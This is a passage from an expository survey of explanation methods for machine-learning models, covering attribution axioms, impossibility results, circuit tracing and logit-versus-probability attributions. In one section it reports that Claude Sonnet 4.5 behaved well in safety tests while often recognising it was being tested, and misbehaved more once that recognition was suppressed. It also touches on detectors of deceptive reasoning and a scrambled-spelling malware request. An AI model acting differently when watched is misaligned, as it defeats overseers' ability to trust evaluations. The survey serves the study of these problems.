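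Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path. The result extends to networks with ReLUs wherever the attribution exists and the paths don't run along kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

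Even the repaired theorem allows a large family of methods, including integrated gradients, which follow a straight line, and Shapley values, which average over all the paths that switch features one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats symmetric features equally, and claimed that no other single path does. Other researchers found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored the claim for paths that don't double back by also requiring that a feature's credit not depend on its units, so that recording income in cents or dollars makes no difference. That requirement is sensible, but it helps to choose a method only if one has already decided that completeness is worth having.

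### What completeness takes for granted

Completeness makes the attributions add up to a difference between two scores, so they are only as meaningful as that difference. If the score is an insurance premium, the difference is a sum of money, and it makes sense to say that one feature accounts for 40 dollars of it and another for 20. Sundararajan and colleagues, who also use the example of insurance premiums, call completeness clearly desirable for a score used "in a numeric sense, and not just to pick the top label".

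The remark limits the whole approach. Completeness presupposes a number whose differences mean something, and the loan model's margin may not be one. Each point of the margin is worth money if the bank ties its interest rate to it. But if the bank only checks whether the margin is above 0, it could use the cube of the margin instead and approve the same applicants, because cubing keeps every sign. Cubing also keeps the applicants in the same order.

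The attributions do change. The four margins of −1, 1, −1 and 5 become −1, 1, −1 and 125. With the applicant at (0,0) as the baseline, Shapley values now give 64 to income and 62 to savings, and the share that goes to savings rises from a third to almost a half. Other rescalings that preserve the decisions and the order can bring the share as close to zero or to a half as one likes. So "savings earned a third" depends on the scale of the margin, and a bank that looks only at the sign has no use for that scale. (The choice between logits and probabilities is also a choice of scale.)

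This objection doesn't affect many practical uses of attributions, because they don't need exact shares. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question classifier used the word "charles" as evidence that the answer would be yes or no. They also noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions in a network for predicting the activity of molecules, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases an engineer could see from the attributions where to look, and any reasonable scale would have been enough.

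A method that satisfies the dummy axiom gives zero attribution to any feature the model ignores, so a nonzero attribution proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere, though not necessarily near the input in question. An attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled out.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

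People often read attributions as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no complete and linear method can support such inferences in general.

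The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses about a model, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the score" and "raising it slightly lowers the score". A good test would often detect the second hypothesis when it is true and seldom raise a false alarm when the first is true. The theorem shows that, across all the models in question, the lowest detection rate is never higher than the highest false-alarm rate, so the user could do equally well by ignoring the attributions and tossing a coin.

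A model with one feature shows why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model is F(x) = x. The second rises three times as fast until x = 0.5, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls at a rate of 1. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. The proof generalises this construction to any behaviour near the input and any attribution, producing a model that has both by adjusting the score far from the input, where the baseline is.

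The theorem needs three conditions besides completeness and linearity:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple bends elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give correct answers for them. The loan model fails the first condition because its inputs are yes/no, but it shows a similar mismatch. Savings receive 2 points of credit, but this applicant would lose 4 points without them, and they would add 0 points for someone without an income.

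The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may rarely resemble its counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. For one very simple family of curves with random coefficients, they prove that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested how well attributions predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

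On the tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, which makes sense because they use only the model's behaviour near the input. On the images, every method was close to guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but the experiments used small networks and two particular questions, so they don't show that attributions are always useless.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels and record the output. This takes many queries for one question, but the reliability of the answer can be guaranteed if the output cannot change faster than the input. Under that condition, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries for ten pixels would detect an output change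 of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the explained prediction alone would allow. SHAP is not informative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree could produce whatever SHAP values the user receives and still make any predictions on a finite set of other cases. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited.

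Some explanations of the decision pass the test even for trees of unlimited depth. One is a perfect anchor, a rule such as "income above 30,000" where every case that meets it gets the same decision, much like a sufficient reason. Another is the closest input with a different decision, because everything closer must share the original decision. But an anchor that holds for only 95% of cases is uninformative for these trees, and so is a counterfactual that might not be the closest. The tools people use to find counterfactuals don't guarantee that they find the closest one. Explaining the decision is therefore an advantage here only when the explanation comes with a proof.

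### Choosing the axioms

If the axioms determined the attributions, users would at least know that different methods agree. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that to a large extent they do. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy (which they call sensitivity) gives a smooth model the attributions

∇F(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

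where ∇F(x₀) is the list of gradients at any chosen point x₀, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. If the method also responds in a controlled way to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all such methods agree on it exactly.

The guarantee is useful only for nearly linear models, which people seldom need help understanding. The loan model has a kink, where the curvature has no limit. For this model, the gradient at the input gives 6 and 4, while integrated gradients give 4 and 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the bound on the remainder grows as the smoothed model gets closer to the real one. They conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. In one version of their alternative, a feature's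 attribution is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary.

Even a single method may rank features differently from one training run to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature).

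In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that choosing axioms is "a modeling decision". Their July 2026 taxonomy sorts methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the network's layers. They argue that no method avoids such choices and offer a checklist for reporting them.

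The first choice is the least visible, and it can change the answer a lot. Suppose that half the bank's applicants have both income and savings and the other half have neither, so the average margin is 2. The applicant at (1,1) is 3 points above that average. One version of SHAP treats an absent feature as varying independently of the others, so it includes combinations that never occur. It gives income 2 points and savings 1. Another version uses only combinations that do occur. Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so each gets 1.5 points.

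Sarpong and Commey are right that neither answer is a mistake in itself, but a baseline can be wrong for a specific question. If an applicant already has an income and wants to know what the savings added, the right comparison is with (1,0), which credits savings with 4 points. The baseline of (0,0) credits them with 2, which does not answer the applicant's question under any choice of axioms.

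## Explaining the mechanism

Integrated gradients give income 4 points and savings 2 in both versions of the loan model, the one with the ReLU and the one that multiplies the two inputs. The sufficient reasons are also the same, since both versions treat all four possible applicants alike. Suppose the bank starts accepting half values, for part-time income and small savings. The ReLU version would reject an applicant with 0.5 of each (a margin of 0), while the multiplying version would approve the same applicant (a margin of 1). The results for the original four applicants don't show which decision the model will make, but someone who knows how it computes its margin can predict it before such an applicant applies.

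Kästner and Crook base their argument in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* on predictions of this kind. They describe most XAI research as a divide-and-conquer strategy, which matches each situation with a suitable method. LIME or a counterfactual may answer a narrow question well, but many such answers together do not explain how the system works as a whole. That requires functional understanding, which means knowing what a system's working parts are, what each does and how they produce its behaviour together. Kästner and Crook think that safety depends on this understanding, because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive.

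One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this problem. An attribution could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts others like it, which would matter if a similar model scanned luggage for weapons.

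Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study a trained model as biologists study an organism. Researchers would break a behaviour into sub-functions, assign each one to a part of the system, and manipulate that part to test the assignment. In the loan model, the sub-functions are a credit for income and a bonus for having both income and savings. The hidden unit produces the bonus, so switching that unit off should make the bonus disappear.

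### What makes an explanation mechanistic

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the neural network alone. For a language model, this includes everything up to the probabilities for the next token, but not the software that draws a token, calls a tool or coordinates several models. A mechanistic explanation in this sense ends at the scores, and a full account of why an agent issued a refund would also have to cover the rest of the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter most where many models interact.

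An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, unlike a convenient fiction, which may help people predict what the model will do without corresponding to anything inside it.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the chain of causes from input to output without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds, each easy to give for the loan model. A statistical explanation is that approved applicants are more likely than others to have savings. An explanation by purpose is that the model approves people in order to limit the bank's losses. An explanation by general law is that models trained on repayment records favour people with an income. All three could be true, but none mentions the hidden unit.

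An explanation is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong. The claim that the hidden unit adds 4 points to the margin would be false if switching the unit off lowered the margin by 3.

The definition comes with a standard of success. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own. A printed table of the four margins is behaviourally faithful to the loan model, but it has no step that corresponds to the hidden unit.

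### Activation patching

Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on, because researchers can read every internal number, overwrite any of them and run the model again. The basic experiment is activation patching. It could test the claim that savings affect the loan model only through the hidden unit:

1. Run the model on the applicant with both income and savings. The hidden unit has the value 1, and the margin is 5.
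2. Run it on a reference applicant who has income but no savings. The hidden unit has the value 0, and the margin is 1. Store the 0.
3. Run the first applicant again, but overwrite the hidden unit's value with the stored 0 and let the rest of the calculation proceed. The margin is now −1 + 2 + 0 = 1.
4. Subtract the patched margin from the original one. The effect is 5 − 1 = 4.

The patched margin equals the reference applicant's margin, so the hidden unit accounts for everything that savings did. Barez and colleagues give the general formula. For a set of components S and an input x,

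effect of S = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to its reference value))

where f is the model and M turns its output into a single number, often the difference between two logits. The reference value may come from another input, as here, or it may be zero or the component's average. The result can depend on that choice, much as attributions depend on the baseline.

The effect of the hidden unit also depends on M. If M records only whether the applicant gets the loan, the effect is zero, because the applicant's margin stays above 0 after patching. Researchers who measure a logit difference are testing how the model produces a score, and a component that affects the score may not change the decision.

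Patching can also put a model into a state that no input produces. Copying the value 1 into the hidden unit for the applicant with savings but no income raises the margin from −1 to 3, and the model approves the loan. This shows what the unit can do, but not that any applicants without an income get loans because of it, since the unit is never active for them.

A refinement called path patching changes the value that travels along a single connection. Income affects the margin in two ways, directly and through the hidden unit. For the applicant with both inputs, setting income to 0 on only the direct path lowers the margin by 2, and setting it to 0 on only the path through the hidden unit lowers the margin by 4. An attribution of 4 to income would not show that there are two paths.

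Large networks have too many connections to test by hand. One automated method works backwards from the output, tests each connection and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold. Researchers call the remaining connections a circuit. A quicker method uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections from two forward runs, each on a different input, and one backward pass. These estimates can be wrong where the model behaves nonlinearly between the two inputs.

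### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A circuit is useful as an explanation only if people can understand its parts, but most neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building a second model from parts that are easier to understand and studying that model instead.

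A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs process the information at each position with large collections of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, whose units they call features. A feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature activities at layer k, the substitute's version of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

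ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where the W are learned weights. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output while penalising activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, an average of 235 features out of 30 million are active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading examples of text that activate it. (Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, put an internal state into words directly.)

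The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place of its MLPs. Its outputs don't always match the original's, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local version for each prompt. They add error terms that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention pattern (which positions the model draws information from) and the scaling factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The local version then gives exactly the original's output, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

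With those quantities fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and Ameisen and colleagues can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

the activity of the source times the weight between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. The loan model is simple enough to have such a graph without any replacement. For the applicant with both income and savings, the hidden unit receives 1 from each and −1 from a constant, which makes 1. The margin receives 2 directly from income, 4 from the hidden unit and −1 from a constant, which makes 5.

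These numbers are attributions with zero activity as the baseline, but there is much less dispute about how to divide credit here because the standard methods agree on linear functions. However, the graph applies to only one prompt and takes the attention pattern as given.

A full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the same features in that model.

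### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have done so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it could have learned from similar sentences that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", with no step in between. An explanation in terms of the prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the words "Dallas" and "capital" matter in both.

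In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which was the intermediate step. The word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features promoted "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model by pushing its activity below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

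In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They identified the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model output "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If a memorised link from Dallas to Austin had been the only route, changing Texas to California should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly.

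The graph also contained the shortcut, with direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much each route contributes without intervention, because the experiment suppressed one route unusually strongly. "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation of this answer.

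### Adding 36 and 59

According to the attribution graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel, rather than by the method children learn at school. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other combines a final 6 with a final 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

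Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the activity of particular features:

| Features suppressed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |

In the second row, the answer stayed about the same size but its last digit changed to 8. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8, but adding 6 to itself would then give 92 in the third row, where the answer was 91. Their firmer result is that disrupting the last digit left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and disrupting the estimate didn't affect the last digit. In the school method, by contrast, the tens digit depends on the ones, because 6 + 9 produces a 1 to carry.

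Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation too, and found the same features involved as before.

Here the output was correct and the account correctly described how to add, but neither showed how the model had reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the account didn't match the mechanism because the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas the circuits that do the arithmetic developed because they helped it produce the right numbers. So the mismatch does not require any intention to mislead.

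The addition features also support the claim that mechanisms help to predict behaviour on new inputs. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums, including a list of academic references. There, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998, as expected from the explanation drawn from sums.

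### How well the replacement matches the original

The obvious objection to these results is that an attribution graph describes a replacement model rather than the original. A feature of the replacement may have no counterpart in the original, so by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition it is not yet an ontic explanation.

The mismatch is large enough to matter. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for a small 18-layer language model and compared the two on prompts where the original's prediction was correct but not too confident. Without the error terms, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the MLP activity by a standard measure, and the remainder goes into error terms, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled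 spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace why the model refused.

Even an accurate replacement can have a different structure from the original model. Given the pattern "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", one type of replacement produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer type collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The collapsed version is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model passes the information along step by step.

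Holding the attention pattern fixed can hide the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B when asked which of three dates was the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that happened in the attention layers.

The reply is that the interventions take place in the original model. The swap that produced "Sacramento" changed the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so the replacement model, whatever its flaws, had captured something that the original uses. This reply works for the cases that Lindsey and colleagues present, but those cases cover only part of what the graphs contain. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Some of the agreement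 between graphs and interventions is also automatic, because their procedure prevents indirect effects within the layers it changes. They therefore relied mostly on changes in the model's answers. When they compared the replacement and the original more generally, small changes had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers.

The published cases are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

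*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, offers an outside check. Goodfire built a replacement for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and gave it the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should end in a later year. Other researchers had already analysed the original model's neurons on this task and found some that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

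The replacement turned up relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, including several that promote large numbers, but the overall picture was messier. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, and a third promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and notes that averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the clutter. The test suggests that someone can use a graph to find the right parts of a model and still have a poor idea of the rule those parts carry out together.

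Feature labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to represent any sum ending in 5. Checking it against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

### Whether large models can be reverse-engineered

Some critics think better tools won't solve the problem. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. The commentary argues that if a paragraph could capture what they do, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these will tend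 to be the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. The route from Dallas to Austin can be described in a sentence because it accounts for a tiny part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku can do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, since an exact account of a network would include a lot of noise. But they admit that guarantees about critical systems may need very precise explanations, and the point about unusual cases still holds there.

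Explaining the mechanism also depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, which is that people can come to understand most or all of what matters in a model's behaviour. The alternative is that models rely on alien concepts that affect the output but that no human could understand. They do not argue that the optimistic assumption is true, and regard it as an open problem.

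AI Frontiers also cites a 2023 study in which researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. Their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The commentary calls the returns on a decade of such research "roughly nonexistent". It prefers representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. This method also intervenes on a model's internal states, so the disagreement is about how finely to divide the model and how much of it to explain.

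Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reached a similar position in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would concentrate on problems that bear more directly on safety. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features much as transcoders do. The team measured progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce the activity, but later found that it could not say what a given improvement in accuracy was worth.

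The team now wants researchers to test their work on proxy tasks, concrete problems in present-day models that stand in for the problems expected in future ones. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time but had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than the features of a sparse autoencoder.

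The result undermines the claim that looking inside models has produced nothing useful. But it is weak evidence for the value of detailed explanation, because the researchers controlled an internal state without knowing how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its behaviour.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several reasons why complete explanations still seem far off. Features overlap within and across layers, and the errors of sparse methods show no sign of disappearing. Models now act over many steps with tools, so an explanation would have to cover more. When an experimenter disables one part of a model, other parts can also compensate (self-repair), which makes the disabled part seem less important than it is.

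The team does not want ambitious work to stop, and calls it "one bet among several". It also accepts that a proxy task can be about understanding, as long as the explanation yields a prediction that could fail. The Dallas experiment meets that condition, because the two-step explanation predicted "Sacramento" and the memorisation explanation did not. Researchers still disagree about how they should spend their time, and about whether many local successes will ever add up to an understanding of a whole model.

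### When mechanistic evidence is needed

Barez and colleagues surveyed methods up to mid-2026 and found the field still divided between those who want useful interventions now and those who want complete causal explanations. They say the common belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. Even a correct explanation may not give control, because an intervention that works on one task or model can fail on another. Together with the Sonnet case, this means that researchers can have either control or an explanation without the other.

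The survey recommends mechanistic analysis only for some purposes. Behavioural tests take less time and fewer resources, and attributions can help locate a fault. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence necessary when someone has to establish how a model produced a behaviour, not just that it did. Their example is a detector that flags deceptive reasoning based on a model's internal states. An intervention can help show whether the flag is a false alarm. If it isn't, explaining why the model deceives takes further analysis of its internals. They also consider mechanistic evidence necessary when a model's aims may not appear in its outputs, and when a guarantee has to hold for inputs unlike those in the tests.

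Current methods fall well short of some of these needs. Most explain the choice of one token, while the behaviour in question may unfold over thousands. An explanation may also identify one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same result, and there may be no single correct description to find.

The gap is widest for another use on the survey's list, verifying that a model lacks a capability. However many times testers fail to get a model to do something, it may still be able to do it. An explanation of the mechanism could in principle settle the matter, but only if it were complete, because the capability could lie in a part that nobody has explained.

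## Which score to explain: logit, probability or difference

So far, "score" has meant the loan model's margin, which equals its approve logit because its reject logit is always 0. In most classifiers, every option has a logit that varies with the input, so anyone explaining "the score" has to choose among one option's logit, its probability, and the difference between two logits. These choices can lead to different explanations of the same output.

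### Adding the same amount to every logit

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, start from a property of softmax called shift invariance. If we add an amount t to every logit, the probability of option c becomes

exp(z_c + t) / Σ_j exp(z_j + t) = e^t · exp(z_c) / (e^t · Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_c

The factor e^t cancels, so every probability stays the same. The amount t can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every option.

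The gradient of each logit does change, because it gains the gradient of t:

∂(z_c + t)/∂x = ∂z_c/∂x + ∂t/∂x

The gradient of a probability combines the gradients of all the logits:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σ_i (δ_ic − p_i) · ∂z_i/∂x

Here δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. The shift adds ∂t/∂x to each logit's gradient, but the weights (δ_ic − p_i) sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the additions cancel.

Suppose an engineer adds 3·x2 to both logits of the loan model. For the applicant with both income and savings, the approve logit rises from 5 to 8 and the reject logit from 0 to 3. The difference is still 5, so the approval probability is still 0.993. The other applicants also keep their probabilities and decisions. But with the applicant at (0,0) as the baseline, the attribution to savings for the approve logit rises from 2 to 5, overtaking the attribution to income, which stays at 4.

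The difference between the logits does not depend on t, because t cancels in the subtraction. Savings get 5 for the approve logit and 3 for the reject logit, so they get 2 for the difference.

Probabilities are immune too, but they divide the credit differently. If income comes first, it raises the approval probability from 0.269 to 0.731, and savings then raise it to 0.993. If savings come first, they add nothing, and income gets the whole rise of 0.724. The Shapley values are therefore 0.593 for income and 0.131 for savings. Savings' share falls from 33% to 18% because they raise the probability only after income has brought it to 0.731, which leaves little room for a further rise.

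| What counts as the output | Income | Savings | Share to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve logit, original model | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Approve logit, shifted model | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Difference between the logits, either model | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Approval probability, either model | 0.593 | 0.131 | 18% |
| Logarithm of that probability, either model | 1.153 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Decision (1 for approve, 0 for reject), either model | 1 | 0 | 0% |

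These are all Shapley values. Integrated gradients give the same values for the logits and the difference, but not for the probability, where they give income 0.527 and savings 0.197. Whether the two methods agree therefore depends on which output is explained.

### What the axioms leave open

The original and shifted loan models are functionally equivalent if the output is the list of probabilities, but not if it is the list of logits. Explaining the approve logit gives savings an attribution of 2 in one model and 5 in the other. This difference violates implementation invariance if the output is the probabilities, but is acceptable if the output is the logits. Lerma and Lucas conclude that integrated gradients must be applied to probabilities, because on logits the method's answers depend on how the model is built.

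Completeness doesn't help us choose which score to explain. The attributions add up to 6 for the original approve logit, 9 for the shifted one and 0.724 for the probability, and each set satisfies the axiom. Neither axiom rules out any of these scores until someone specifies which total the attributions must add up to.

Shifting both logits by the same amount can distort an explanation more than rescaling the margin, as the bank did earlier by cubing it. Rescaling changes the size of the shares, but a shift can give credit to a feature that has no influence on the outcome. Suppose the bank also records whether an application arrived on paper, and someone adds 10 to both logits when it did. The probabilities don't change, but the feature would get 10 points of the approve logit, more than income and savings together.

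### Heatmaps that move while the probabilities stay fixed

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the image classifier VGG19 in this way. They added up the activity at the top left position of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to the logit of every class. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the image regions that matter for a class.

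In the original network, the heatmap for "soccer ball" showed where the ball was. In the altered network, the heatmap based on the logit moved to the top left corner of the picture. The logit heatmaps for the class "maze" in the same picture and for a picture of a dog moved to the same corner. The probabilities did not change, and neither did the heatmaps based on them.

Further training would not correct the altered network. Training changes weights according to their effect on the loss, a measure of error that depends only on the probabilities, and the added amount does not affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a public store of models could make such a change to discredit a model, and that testers who compared outputs would not notice.

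That shift was sabotage, and an ordinary network may not contain one. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that the problem also arises in normal training. They kept a pre-trained image network fixed and trained only a new classification layer on top. To test the heatmaps, they arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's picture. They first showed that two classification layers with identical predictions could score 65.7% and 11.9% on this test.

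Gairola and colleagues constructed that pair to make the point, but they also trained layers with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own yes/no probability. With this loss, raising every logit together makes the predictions for the wrong classes worse, so training discourages it. The resulting heatmaps located objects consistently better across several attribution methods and kinds of pre-training. This would be expected if the usual loss leaves an arbitrary shift in the logits, but Gairola and colleagues offer the shift only as a hypothesis, and the two losses may differ in other relevant ways.

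The shift also matters to developers who train on the explanations themselves, for example by penalising a network when its heatmap falls on the background instead of the object. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that such a penalty can change the heatmap without changing any prediction, which defeats the penalty's purpose. To avoid this, the paper computes heatmaps for the difference between classes.

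### A difference needs a rival

A model with two options has only one difference to explain, but with three, someone has to choose which two options to compare. Suppose the bank can also refer an application to a member of staff, and the refer option has a logit of 3·x2. The applicant with both income and savings then has logits of 5 for approve, 3 for refer and 0 for reject, and still gets the loan.

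If we ask why the model preferred approval to rejection, income gets 4 and savings get 2. If we ask why it preferred approval to referral, income gets 4 and savings get −1, because savings raise the score for referral more than the score for approval. Both answers are correct because they address different questions, much like the contrasts on Räz's list of things an applicant might ask.

Comparing the approve logit with the average of all the logits avoids the need to pick a rival. This difference also stays the same when the same amount is added to every logit, and here it gives income 2.67 and savings 0.33. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses this comparison to trace a language model's choice of token back through its components. It subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary so that a component gets credit for making the token more probable but not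 for raising every logit equally.

An unweighted average of the logits counts a token that the model would never choose as much as a close competitor. The log probability treats rivals more realistically because its gradient is the token's logit gradient minus an average of all the logit gradients, with each token weighted by its current probability.

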